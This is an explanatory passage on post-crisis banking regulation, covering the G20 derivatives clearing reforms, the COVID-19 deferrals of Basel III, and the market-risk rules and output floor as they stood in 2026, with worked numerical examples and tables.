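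Elliott and Santos argued for moderation, though not in reply to the book. They compared capital requirements to insurance, which costs something in good years, and expected investors to want at least somewhat higher returns if banks issued many shares at once. Very high requirements may also push loans towards lenders outside the rules, an effect Elliott and Santos left for further research. A practical objection comes from the euro area, where supervisors let banks raise their capital ratios by shrinking, and loans fell. Admati and Hellwig addressed this too, by proposing to stop dividends and make banks raise new equity.

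The objection about shrinking is a weak reason to keep the ratio low, because it concerns how banks reach a higher ratio. Cecchetti himself moved towards the critics. In 2014 he recommended seriously considering further increases, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2017), in *Regulatory Reform*, called capital requirements and levels "not high enough". Large banks had by then gone well beyond 7% with little visible harm to lending, which supports requiring more than Basel III did. It is much weaker support for requiring 20% of total assets, which is far outside the range that the official models or the 2022 evaluation examined.

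## The derivatives reforms promised for the end of 2012

Regulators wrote the Basel III rules before setting start dates, but for derivatives the G20 leaders set the deadline first. At their Pittsburgh summit on 25 September 2009, just over a year after Lehman Brothers failed, they promised in a few sentences to overhaul a largely unregulated market and to finish most of the work by the end of 2012. No country met the deadline in full, and the European Union's first clearing requirement for banks did not take effect until June 2016.

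### Four promises in one paragraph

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a company's ability to pay its debts. In an interest rate swap, one bank pays another a fixed rate on an agreed sum, the notional amount, and receives a variable rate in return. Most derivatives trade over the counter (OTC), so the two parties deal directly with each other rather than on an exchange. Each relies on the other to pay, sometimes for decades. The insurer AIG had used OTC derivatives to sell protection against losses on mortgage securities, and in September 2008 it could not raise the collateral its trading partners demanded.

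The leaders wanted standardised contracts to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms "where appropriate", so that more people could see the prices. They also wanted these contracts to go through central counterparties, or clearing houses, which guarantee payment to both sides. They wanted all OTC contracts reported to trade repositories, which are databases that regulators can search. Contracts that did not go through a clearing house would be subject to higher capital requirements.

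The end-2012 deadline covered trading and clearing. The sentence on repositories contained no date, though the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) lists end-2012 as the due date for reporting too. The leaders did not define "standardised" or settle whose rules would apply when banks from two countries traded with each other. The FSB published 21 recommendations on such practical matters in October 2010, but by then the United States had passed its law.

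### Three banks and a clearing house

Suppose that, at today's prices, Bank A owes Bank B €100 million on a swap, B owes Bank C €90 million and C owes A €80 million. The three debts add up to €270 million. A clearing house replaces each contract with two new ones, so that every bank deals only with the clearing house. It then nets what each bank owes against what it is owed.

| € million | Owes | Is owed | Net position with the clearing house |
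|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 80 | Owes 20 |
| Bank B | 90 | 100 | Is owed 10 |
| Bank C | 80 | 90 | Is owed 10 |

If A fails without clearing, B has a €100 million claim on a bankrupt bank and still owes C €90 million. B may then fail too. With clearing, the gap is only €20 million, and the clearing house has money set aside to fill it. It might hold €14 million of margin (collateral) from A and €2 million that A paid into a common default fund. If the clearing house adds €1 million of its own capital, the remaining €3 million comes out of what B and C paid into the fund.

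B and C no longer have to worry much about A, but both now depend on the clearing house. If it has asked for too little margin, or several banks fail at once, all its members share the loss at the same moment. The clearing house also demands more margin when prices swing, which takes cash from many banks just when cash is scarce.

Clearing only some contracts can increase an exposure. Suppose B also owes A €70 million on currency contracts that no clearing house accepts. Before clearing, A and B could set the two debts against each other, leaving A owing €30 million. Once the swap moves to the clearing house, they can no longer do so, and A is exposed to B for the full €70 million. The promise to clear standardised contracts was therefore sound only if enough of the market moved to clearing houses and the remaining contracts had their own collateral.

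### The count at the deadline and afterwards

In October 2011, the FSB warned that few members had the necessary laws or regulations in place (FSB, 2012). When the deadline passed at the end of 2012, no jurisdiction had completed the reforms, according to the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2013). Fewer than half of the 19 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, had the legal framework they needed. Japan already required banks to clear some contracts, and the United States began to do so on 11 March 2013.

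Platform trading was furthest behind. As of October 2012, only the United States had passed a law requiring it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing G-20 Reform of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets* (2013). The FSB counted three jurisdictions with rules in force or about to take effect, and some of those rules were older than the Pittsburgh promise.

The FSB's *Ninth Progress Report on Implementation of OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2015) found that by July 2015 most members had given their regulators the basic legal powers, but few had a framework for platform trading. The later counts list EU members separately, for a total of 24 jurisdictions.

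| Rule | April 2013, of 19 | June 2017, of 24 | November 2022, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade reporting | About half expected rules for some contracts by mid-2013 | 19 | 23 |
| Central clearing | About half had a legal framework | 17 | 17 |
| Margin for uncleared trades | Few had taken any steps | 14 | 16 |

The 2017 figures come from the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2017), except those for margin, which come from Mondo Visione's *FSB Reports on Reforms to OTC Derivatives Markets* (2017). The 2022 figures come from the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022), which counts a reform as fully implemented only when the rules cover over 90% of transactions. The FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2020) shows that 13 jurisdictions had implemented the platform trading reform by 2018, and the number was still 13 in 2022.

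Counting jurisdictions makes the reforms look less complete than they are, because a small market counts as much as the American one. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) called implementation "largely complete" and said that the countries with work left accounted for little of the world's trading. Those countries are moving slowly. The FSB's latest table of changes, which covers September 2024 to January 2026, lists none for derivatives.

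The first obligations in the two largest jurisdictions took effect as follows:

| | Due date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade reporting | End of 2012 | 2012, dealers first | February 2014 |
| Central clearing | End of 2012 | March 2013 | June 2016 |
| Platform trading | End of 2012 | February 2014 | January 2018 |

The United States began requiring central clearing about three and a half years after the Pittsburgh summit, and the EU almost seven years after it. In April 2013 the FSB still expected the EU to start phasing in the requirement from early 2014.

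### Laws first, then rules, then systems

Unlike the pay principles of 2009, compulsory clearing required powers that few supervisors had. Most countries had to pass a new law, write detailed rules under it, and then give firms time to adapt. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and Japan also legislated that year. The EU proposed its law in 2010 and adopted it in 2012, but technical standards still had to follow. Two US agencies shared the work. By April 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees most swaps, had many of its rules in place, but the Securities and Exchange Commission had not finished most of its own.

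Banks in smaller countries traded mainly with American, European and Japanese dealers, so a local law that clashed with the rules in those three markets would have been useless. Some of these countries delayed their own legislation until they could see those rules, according to WatersTechnology's *FSB Sees Some Progress in OTC Reform*.

The need for new infrastructure was a smaller obstacle in the large markets than elsewhere. In October 2012 the FSB concluded that clearing houses and repositories were in place and could grow, and that uncertainty about the rules was the main thing holding them back. But some regulators elsewhere reported that no clearing house open to their banks accepted the contracts those banks traded most. Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that thought their markets could not yet support compulsory clearing. Repositories also faced privacy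 and secrecy laws, which in some countries prevented a bank from naming the other party to a trade.

### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

A swap between a bank in New York and a bank in Frankfurt could fall under both American and European law, and each law required the banks to use a clearing house that its own authorities had approved. The banks could obey both laws only by using a clearing house that both sets of authorities had approved. In December 2012 regulators from ten jurisdictions, including the United States and the EU, published some shared understandings on cross-border trades, and the FSB wanted them to settle the remaining conflicts by September 2013.

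The European Commission did not declare American rules for clearing houses equivalent to its own until 2016, and European authorities could not recognise American clearing houses until it did. Without recognition, European banks would have faced much higher capital requirements for using them, so the Commission kept postponing those requirements while the two sides argued.

Much of the argument concerned margin on futures, which the same American clearing houses also handled. European rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements but allowed a broker to offset one client's position against another's. American rules required enough for only one day but did not allow offsetting. Each side could honestly say its own rule was safer, because which rule required more margin depended on the clients' positions. Suppose margin is €1 per contract for one day or about €1.40 for two.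 If one client has bought 100 contracts and another has sold 60, the European method requires €56, on the difference of 40 contracts, and the American method requires €160. If both clients have bought, the European method requires €224 and the American method still requires €160.

The CFTC and the Commission announced a compromise on 10 February 2016, and the Commission adopted its equivalence decision on 15 March. American clearing houses that wanted recognition had to apply the two-day standard to their members' own futures positions, but not to clients' positions. The CFTC in turn accepted many European rules in place of its own. A similar agreement on trading platforms followed in December 2017, a month before the EU's platform rule took effect.

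### Margin for the trades that stayed outside

The leaders had not mentioned margin in Pittsburgh, but they added it at their Cannes summit in November 2011. This time they asked the Basel Committee, IOSCO and others to have draft standards ready for consultation by June 2012 (FSB, 2013). The final standard appeared in September 2013, five years after Lehman failed but only 22 months after the request.

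It requires two kinds of collateral. Variation margin covers the change in a contract's value so far. Initial margin covers what a party could lose while replacing the contract after the other side defaults, estimated at 99% confidence over ten days. Both parties must post initial margin, and neither may use what it receives for its own business. This makes uncleared trades safer but more expensive, which gives banks a reason to clear whatever trades they can.

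The largest dealers began exchanging initial margin in September 2016, and smaller firms followed in stages. The threshold fell from €3 trillion of uncleared derivatives to €8 billion in the last phase, which began in September 2022. The committees had postponed that phase during the pandemic. Countries were late here too. In August 2016 the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2016) predicted that a substantial number would miss the schedule, and the following June ten of the 24 still did not have the agreed rules in force. But the number with comprehensive rules had risen from three to 14 in under a year.

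In December 2025 the Basel Committee and IOSCO reviewed the standard, found that countries had implemented it effectively and proposed no changes, according to a release carried by Mondo Visione. They were reviewing their own standard, but nine years of practice would probably have exposed any serious conflict between national versions.

### How far clearing rose

The FSB estimated that at the end of February 2013 the 15 largest dealers had cleared about 40% of their interest rate derivatives by notional amount. For credit derivatives, the share was about 12% across all market participants. The American clearing obligation began less than two weeks later, so legal requirements cannot explain much of this clearing. Dealers had cleared swaps with one another since 1999, and they knew that the new laws and higher capital charges were coming.

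By the end of 2017, about 75% of interest rate derivatives and 55% of credit default swaps, the main kind of credit derivative, were cleared, according to statistics from the Bank for International Settlements. These figures overstate the cleared share because a cleared trade is counted as two contracts and an uncleared trade as one. Correcting for that gives roughly 60% and 38%. The comparison with 2013 is still rough because the two sets of figures cover different firms, but the increase looks too large to be caused by differences in counting.

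Transparency improved less. Dealers were already reporting well over 90% of interest rate and credit derivatives to repositories in mid-2012, but the FSB's 2025 review found less progress in using the data than in clearing. One difficulty from the start was that repositories collected different fields in different formats, so nobody could simply add up the data.

### Did the deadline help?

The deadline was arguably useful because governments could be held to a specific date, which was much harder to forget than a promise to act "in due course" would have been. The FSB published reports on their progress, for several years twice a year, and after the deadline passed its chairman wrote to all members asking them to commit to a timetable. Most members had the necessary legal powers by 2015.

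But the two most important jurisdictions, the United States and the European Union, hardly needed the G20's deadline. The US Treasury had proposed compulsory clearing in May 2009, four months before the Pittsburgh summit, and the European Commission was working on its own plans that summer. Many other jurisdictions were more concerned with what the US and EU were doing than with the deadline. It probably had the most effect on mid-sized markets, which had enough trading to justify a law but no crisis of their own to prompt one.

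Critics can fairly blame the order of events for the conflicts that followed. The main international principles for clearing houses appeared in April 2012, almost two years after Congress had acted and when the EU's law was nearly complete. By then each side had its own law to defend. Regulators could have found some of the conflicts earlier by drafting together, though the FSB was right that they were "not unexpected, given the complexity and novelty of the reforms". The margin standard suggests as much, since countries that worked from a shared text wrote broadly compatible rules, though many did so late.

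Waiting for a full text in 2009 would have been risky too, because it might have delayed the American law until the political will had gone. Even an agreed text can take a decade to reach national law, as Basel III did. Agreeing a short common text on cross-border trades before the statutes were passed would have taken much less time than the years Washington and Brussels later spent on equivalence.

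## The COVID deferrals of March and April 2020

When the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, regulators had not finished the programme they began after Lehman Brothers failed. Smaller firms had yet to start exchanging initial margin on uncleared derivatives, and the last part of Basel III was due to start in January 2022. On 27 March, 16 days after the announcement, the GHOS postponed that part of Basel III by a year. It acted even faster than the IASB had in October 2008, and both decisions eased the demands on banks.

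### What moved and what stayed

The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) lists three postponed standards. One of them, the December 2017 package, includes an output floor, which is phased in and limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. On 3 April the Committee also postponed a change to its rules for the world's most important banks and, together with IOSCO, the last two phases of the margin rules.

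| Standard | Old date | New date | Decided in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Basel III standards of December 2017 | January 2022 | January 2023 | 27 March |
| End of the output floor's transition | January 2027 | January 2028 | 27 March |
| Revised market-risk framework of January 2019 | January 2022 | January 2023 | 27 March |
| Revised disclosure rules of December 2018 | January 2022 | January 2023 | 27 March |
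| Revised framework for global systemically important banks | 2021 | 2022 | 3 April |
| Initial margin, firms with over €50 billion of uncleared derivatives | September 2020 | September 2021 | 3 April |
| Initial margin, firms with over €8 billion | September 2021 | September 2022 | 3 April |

These decisions left unchanged the requirements that banks already had to meet, including the 4.5% common equity minimum, the liquidity coverage ratio and the margin rules for the largest dealers. They also did not change the content of the postponed standards.

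The GHOS said it postponed Basel III because banks and supervisors needed their staff to deal with the pandemic. The Basel Committee (2020) cited displaced staff and volatile markets as reasons for deferring the margin rules. Staffing is a more convincing reason for the margin deferral than for the Basel III one. The firms next in line for the margin rules had five months left to prepare, and many of their employees were suddenly working from home. Basel III was not due to start for another 21 months. Banks take a long time to build and test new systems, so they needed 2020 to prepare, but the GHOS could have waited a few months to see how long the disruption would last. Its announcement contained no estimate of how much staff time the postponement would free.

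Regulators had also delayed the margin rules before the pandemic. They had moved the start from December 2015 to September 2016, as the National Law Review reported, and in July 2019 the Basel Committee (2019) announced a one-year delay to the final phase. That phase ended up two years and nine months behind the original schedule, and the pandemic accounts for only one year of the delay.

Countries also had to adopt the postponement themselves. When JD Supra, a legal news site, covered the margin decision, the American regulators had not yet extended their own deadlines, so a firm in New York still had to prepare for September 2020.

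### The guidance of 3 April

Governments were guaranteeing bank loans and letting borrowers pause repayments. Under the ordinary rules, banks might have treated many of those borrowers as in default and set aside more capital just when governments wanted them to lend. The Basel Committee's *Measures to reflect the impact of Covid-19* (2020) dealt with this in three pages.

For a loan guaranteed by a government, a bank could use the government's risk weight instead of the borrower's. This only confirmed what the rules already allowed. If the guarantee covers the full loan and the government's risk weight is zero, a company loan that would otherwise need €8 of capital needs none.

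Payment holidays required more interpretation. A bank normally has to treat a loan as past due or in default once a payment is more than 90 days late. The Committee let banks leave the holiday out when counting the days late, so a borrower who was 30 days late when a six-month holiday began would still be 30 days late when it ended. The bank still had to judge whether the borrower was likely to make the rescheduled payments, and to treat the loan as in default if not.

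The guidance on expected credit losses matters most for comparison with 2008. Under IFRS 9, a bank first books the losses it expects on a loan over the next 12 months. If the risk of default rises significantly, it must book the losses expected over the loan's remaining life. If these amounts are €1 and €4, reclassifying the loan costs the bank €3 at once, even if the borrower has missed no payment. The Committee told banks that a payment holiday or guarantee should not automatically trigger reclassification, and that they should give weight to long-term trends and government support.

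It also let countries soften the effect on capital. For 2020 and 2021, banks could add back up to the full transitional amount, roughly the difference between provisions under the new accounting method and the old one. They then had to phase out the add-back evenly over three years and publish their capital ratios with and without it. This is close to the remedy Sir David Tweedie had preferred in 2008. The losses stayed in the accounts, where investors could see them, and supervisors adjusted only the capital calculation. They agreed on it 23 days after the WHO's announcement, although they already had a transitional rule to extend.

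### Postponement, release and suspension

The measures often grouped together as "regulatory relief" differ greatly depending on whether the rule was already in force. Postponing a future rule leaves banks' existing capital requirements in place. Releasing a buffer lets banks use capital that the rules set aside for bad times. Suspending a rule in force removes a protection that regulators had decided was necessary.

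The countercyclical buffer is the clearest case of release, because Basel III lets authorities remove it in a downturn. According to the Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021), eight of its 27 member jurisdictions had such a buffer or had announced one when the pandemic began. Six released it in full, one reduced it and one left it unchanged. The other 19 had no countercyclical buffer to release, so some cut other requirements. The Netherlands lowered the extra buffers of its three largest banks from 3% to between 1.5% and 2.5%. Brazil halved its conservation buffer to 1.25%. That cut is harder to classify, because the Basel text explicitly provides for release only of the countercyclical buffer.

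The United States went further and suspended part of a rule in force. From 1 April 2020, large bank holding companies could leave Treasury securities and deposits at the Federal Reserve out of their leverage ratio, and in May regulators let their subsidiary banks do the same. The ratio is tier 1 capital divided by total exposures. It normally counts safe assets in full, so it falls when customers rush to deposit cash. A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of tier 1 capital and $2,000 billion of exposures, including $400 billion of Treasuries and Federal Reserve deposits. If customers deposit another $200 billion and the bank leaves it at the Federal Reserve, the ratio falls from 5% to about 4.5%. With the exclusion, the ratio is 6.25% both before and after the new deposits.

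| | Exposures counted, $ billion | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, before the inflow | 2,000 | 5% |
| Ordinary rule, after the inflow | 2,200 | 4.5% |
| With the exclusion, before or after | 1,600 | 6.25% |

The inflow no longer affects the bank's ratio, as intended, but the bank could now also add $400 billion of ordinary loans before the ratio fell back to 5%. The Basel text partly addresses this problem by letting a country exclude central bank deposits in exceptional times only if it raises the minimum ratio to compensate. It has no such provision for government bonds, which the United States and Canada also excluded.

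| | Start of exclusion | End date first set | End date as of July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 25 March 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 1 January 2021 |
| United States | 1 April 2020 | 31 March 2021 | 31 March 2021 |
| Canada | 9 April 2020 | 30 April 2021 | 31 December 2021 |
| Japan | 30 June 2020 | 31 March 2021 | 31 March 2022 |

The American exclusion expired on schedule, while the other three countries extended theirs. Setting an end date from the start appears to help, since the full rule returns unless somebody acts, but it does not guarantee that the measure will end on time.

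The effect of the American exclusion is uncertain. Afterwards, the eight largest American banks increased their Treasury holdings more than did five smaller rivals, which the leverage ratio constrained less. But the increase came too late to ease the worst of the turmoil in March, and the Basel Committee saw no clear effect on short-term lending against securities. British data give better evidence that the leverage ratio constrained dealers. Before the pandemic, British dealers charged about 0.01 percentage points extra for loans against government bonds when the loans enlarged their balance sheets. By mid-March the extra charge was about 0.08 points.

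The European Union had to pass a law to grant its relief. The European Commission proposed it on 28 April 2020, and it took effect on 27 June, 60 days later and 108 days after the WHO's announcement. The EU's derivatives law had taken about two years from proposal to adoption. The new law combined all the kinds of relief. It postponed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks to January 2023, gave banks longer to absorb expected credit losses into their capital, and let supervisors disregard some failures of banks' market-risk models. It also brought forward a change unrelated to the pandemic, lower capital requirements for loans to small companies, which the EU had already adopted for 2021.

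### What the reviews of 2021 found

No internationally active bank had failed or needed significant public money by July 2021, when the Committee published its early lessons. The Committee concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient, and tested this by examining the price of insuring 83 banks' debt against default. The price rose sharply in March and April 2020, but less for banks with more capital. A common equity ratio 2.6 percentage points higher was associated with an increase about 0.12 points smaller.

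The Committee then split capital into the amount banks were required to hold, including buffers, and the surplus above it. In this smaller sample of 60 banks, only the surplus had a clear relation to the price. Investors were apparently reassured by capital that a bank could lose without falling below the required amount. This is a problem for buffers, which banks are supposed to be able to use.

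Banks hardly used those buffers. Of 232 banks in the Committee's sample, only two used their buffers at any point between the end of 2019 and mid-2020, and one of them had already been doing so. Most did not need to, because governments supported their borrowers and supervisors restricted dividends. But about a third of supervisors mentioned the stigma of being seen to use a buffer. The Committee had tried to remove this stigma with a public statement on 20 March, but supervisors either saw no change in banks' behaviour after such statements or could not tell whether there was one.

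Banks' reluctance to use their buffers probably affected lending. In the euro area, an extra percentage point of surplus capital was associated with about 2.5% more new lending to companies, after adjusting for differences in credit demand. Banks with less than three percentage points of surplus restricted lending most. The evidence that releasing the countercyclical buffer increased lending is weaker. Banks that benefited seem to have lent more, but the effect disappears in some versions of the calculation, and few countries had a buffer large enough for a good test.

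The Committee acknowledged that all these findings share a weakness. Loan guarantees, central bank purchases and payments to households arrived at the same time as the regulatory relief, so nobody can say how banks would have done without that support. In the first quarter of 2020, banks using IFRS 9 increased their provisions by 68%, yet their common equity ratios fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average, even with the provisions fully counted. Better capitalisation partly explains why banks withstood the shock, but governments absorbed a good part of it before it reached them.

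The Financial Stability Board's *Lessons Learnt from the COVID-19 Pandemic from a Financial Stability Perspective* (2021) judged that the international standards had been flexible enough overall. National measures had gone beyond the standards in "a few cases", and countries had already ended many of these measures or would do so by the end of the year. The Board also credited its own monitoring with discouraging countries from acting alone. That is plausible, but the Board's members were judging themselves, and the Board could not observe what they would have done without monitoring.

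### Whether the delay was free

The GHOS did not expect the postponement to weaken banks, because the deferred standards were meant to complement the 2010 rules already in force. Any harm from the postponement would have come in 2022 or later, since the deferred standards were originally due to apply from January 2022. The fact that large banks came through the pandemic well under the 2010 rules is therefore a good argument for those rules, but it proves little about the postponement. If the deferred standards were worth having at all, a year without them did some harm, though perhaps not much.

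In early 2020 several parts of the July 2009 formula for market risk capital rose together: VaR, the multiplier at banks whose losses had exceeded their forecasts too often, and at some banks stressed VaR as well. Supervisors in several countries had to step in, for example by ignoring some of the excess losses or by letting banks leave the latest 12 months out of stressed VaR. The Committee expected the new framework, which relies on stressed data alone, to remove much of the problem. Regulators were therefore adjusting the old formula in the same months that they extended its use by a year. They avoided trouble because markets calmed down and because supervisors had shown that they would adjust the formula again.

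Critics of the deferral worry more about the precedent it set, which they think makes every later request to move a date look more reasonable. Although GHOS members unanimously reaffirmed that they expected full and timely implementation on the new schedule, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all missed the new date of January 2023. This fits the critics' view, but the EU and the United States might have been late in any case, since neither had published draft rules for the December 2017 standards by March 2020. Regulators had also postponed the margin rules twice before the pandemic, which suggests that one delay makes another more likely, but the last phase of those rules began in September 2022, as the revised schedule required.

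The deferral probably did little direct harm to bank safety. It plausibly set back the timetable, but this is unproven. National regulators' work plans from before March 2020 would help to settle whether it did. If their drafts were on course for January 2022 and then slipped by more than a year, the deferral was partly to blame. If they were already behind, the GHOS only made an existing delay official. To test the effect on safety, researchers would have to calculate how much capital each bank would have needed in 2022 under the deferred rules and see whether the banks that fell short later ran into trouble. The Committee's impact study for the first half of 2020 would have helped, but the Committee cancelled it to spare banks the work.

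## The replacement market-risk rules and the final Basel III standards, still being put into law in 2026

In March 2020 the GHOS postponed the part of the crisis response that regulators had not hurried. The Basel Committee worked from 2012 to 2019 on the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which replaces the July 2009 market-risk rules. The Committee completed the rest of Basel III in December 2017. In early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule for either. The European Union and the United Kingdom were weeks away from starting the new market-risk calculation, and the European Commission had already moved to soften it.

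### A slow text that also needed correcting

The Committee published drafts in May 2012, October 2013 and December 2014, and tested the later two on banks' portfolios in several impact studies. It adopted the text in January 2016, seven years and four months after Lehman Brothers failed. Less than two years later, the GHOS found technical problems with the calibration and asked for a review, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The Committee published the final version in January 2019. It estimated that the 2016 text would have raised market-risk requirements by about 40% on average, and that the 2019 text would raise them by about 22%.

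The July 2009 package took ten months from Lehman's collapse and needed adjustments a year later. The FRTB took more than ten years. The extra time made the rule more coherent, but the Committee still had to revise the numbers in it.

The 2016 text expected banks to report under the new rules by the end of 2019. The GHOS postponed this to January 2022 when it ordered the review, and the pandemic delayed it by another year.

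### Expected shortfall

The largest change is to how banks measure possible losses. Expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, replaces value at risk (VaR) at 99%, which does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold.

Suppose a bank considers 200 equally likely ten-day outcomes for each of two portfolios. The 99% VaR is the third-largest loss, because only two of the 200 outcomes are worse. The expected shortfall is the average of the five largest losses.

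| € million | Five largest losses | VaR, 99% | Expected shortfall, 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in large companies | 14, 12, 10, 9, 8 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Insurance sold against company defaults | 60, 40, 10, 9, 8 | 10 | 25.4 |

The two portfolios need the same capital under VaR, but under expected shortfall the second needs more than twice as much as the first because it occasionally loses a great deal. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal (2.34 standard deviations for expected shortfall and 2.33 for VaR). The Committee could therefore change the measure without raising the requirement much for ordinary portfolios.

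Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR. A supervisor can test VaR by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, but testing an average of rare losses requires knowing how large those losses usually are. Expected shortfall also depends heavily on a few extreme observations. If the largest loss in the second portfolio were 100 instead of 60, its expected shortfall would rise to 33.4 while its VaR would stay at 10. The Committee accepted this sensitivity so that the measure would reflect the size of large losses, and it kept VaR for checking models against daily results.

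Banks calibrate the new measure to a period of stress, which removes the overlap between ordinary and stressed VaR in the 2009 formula. The minimum multiplier on the average falls from 3 to 1.5.

### How long it takes to sell

The FRTB assigns each source of risk one of five liquidity horizons, from 10 to 120 days, whereas the VaR formulas assumed 10 days for every position. The horizon is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 40 for the credit spreads of sound companies, 60 for those of riskier companies and 120 for the most complex credit products.

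For a position exposed to a single source of risk, the adjustment is simple:

adjusted loss = ten-day loss × √(horizon ÷ 10)

A position with a ten-day expected shortfall of €10 million counts as €10 million if it consists of large companies' shares, but about €24.5 million if it depends on the credit spreads of risky companies. This difference in treatment addresses the problem of products that banks could not sell in 2008. The new rules still scale losses by the square root of time, as banks did under the old rules, but the stressed data make up for some of that method's weakness.

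### The boundary between the books

Under the earlier rules, an asset's place in the trading book or the banking book depended largely on the bank's stated intentions, so banks could often choose the book with the lower capital requirement. The FRTB lists instruments that supervisors presume to be for trading, and a bank needs its supervisor's approval to treat one differently.

A bank can move an asset to the other book later only in exceptional circumstances, and it may not lower its capital requirement by doing so. If a move would cut the requirement for a bond from €5 million to €2 million, the bank must hold an extra €3 million until the bond matures or leaves its books. This gives banks little reason to choose a book with hindsight, as some chose accounting categories in October 2008.

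### Approval desk by desk

Supervisors used to approve a bank's model for the trading book as a whole, so good forecasts for currencies could make up for poor ones for credit. Under the FRTB, each trading desk must qualify separately. The bank counts how often the desk's losses exceeded its VaR. It also runs a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the gains and losses in the risk model with those in the system the desk uses to price its positions. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach, a set of formulas written by the Committee.

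A bank must also show that it has enough real prices for each risk in the model, normally at least 24 verifiable observations a year. Risks without enough prices carry a separate capital requirement. Banks must use the standardised approach for all securitisations, which ends the July 2009 exception for correlation trading.

These requirements are demanding, and delay has made them harder to meet. The European Commission noted that few banks anywhere had adopted the new models, so outside firms had little reason to build the pooled price data that would help banks meet the requirements. Banks that might have adopted the models then faced higher capital charges for risks with too little price data. Some trading desks also failed the attribution test even though their models were not necessarily bad.

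### The December 2017 standards and the output floor

The rest of the final package deals mostly with loans and operational risk. Since Basel II, large banks had set their capital requirements using their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, and different banks' models could produce very different results for similar loans. The Committee restricted the use of models for lending to large companies and other banks, abolished them for operational risk, and made the standardised formulas more sensitive to risk.

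It then added the output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches alone would give:

risk-weighted assets = the higher of the bank's own calculation and 72.5% × the standardised result

A hypothetical bank calculates €500 billion of risk-weighted assets with its models. The standardised approaches give €800 billion, and the bank must use at least 72.5% of that, or €580 billion. At a common equity requirement of 7%, it needs €40.6 billion instead of €35 billion.

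The case for the floor is that it limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models, even when supervisors cannot prove that the models are optimistic. Critics, especially in European countries where banks keep many low-risk mortgages, objected that it raises requirements most for banks whose loans really are safe. Both can be true of the same bank, because the floor applies whether a low risk estimate comes from safe loans or an optimistic model. This also makes the floor hard for banks to get round.

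The EU set the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it gradually to 72.5% in 2030. The floor would not affect the hypothetical bank until 2028, when it rises to 65% and the bank's minimum becomes €520 billion.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

| | Most of the December 2017 standards | New market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Japan, internationally active banks | March 2024 | March 2024 |
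| European Union | 1 January 2025 | Due 1 January 2027, with relief planned to the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Due January 2027 | Due January 2027; banks' own models January 2028 |
| United States | No final rule | No final rule |

Canada and Japan were the first countries with large international banks to start applying the standards. But in February 2025 Canada's bank supervisor froze the output floor at 67.5%, short of its final level, until further notice, citing uncertainty about what other countries would do.

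The EU put the FRTB into law in two steps. The first law required banks to report the new figures but not to hold capital against them. The second made the capital requirement binding from January 2025, but let the Commission postpone the market-risk part by up to two years if other countries fell behind. The second law entered into force in July 2024, and that same month the Commission postponed the market-risk part to January 2026. In June 2025 it postponed it again, to January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential*, 2025). The EBA (2025), the EU's banking authority, kept in place a no-action letter advising national supervisors not to enforce the new boundary between the books in the meantime.

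After using up its two years of delay, the Commission adopted a third act on 4 June 2026 that would change the content of the rules. The attribution test would be used only for monitoring and would not affect capital. Banks would need fewer prices, and the main part of the standardised charge would be cut by 10%. Banks using their own models could calculate the requirement weekly instead of daily and would hold no capital against the risk of governments defaulting. The relief would last until 31 December 2029.

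The most important measure in the act is an optional multiplier for any bank whose capital requirement would rise under the FRTB. If a bank needs €100 million under the old rules and €125 million under the new ones, a multiplier of 0.8 would cancel the increase. The bank would recalculate the multiplier every three months, based on the approaches it used before the change. In August the EBA (2026) noted that the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the act. Their decision affects how much capital the FRTB will require, but not its start date of 1 January 2027.

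In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, first proposed to apply the rules from January 2025. It postponed the start three times, most recently in January 2025, citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about American plans. It later gave banks that want to use their own market-risk models an extra year.

### Two American proposals

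The Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed their version of both sets of rules on 27 July 2023. Banks objected strongly. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version, but the agencies never formally issued it. On 19 March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

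The first proposal covers the largest banks and those with significant trading activity. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) explains that banks with at least $700 billion in assets would replace their two parallel capital calculations with one that uses standardised methods for loans. Because this calculation would not use banks' own models for loans, an output floor would have no model results to limit there. For trading, banks could use their own models more widely than the Basel text allows. A second proposal would change requirements for most other banks, and a third would revise the surcharge on the largest ones.

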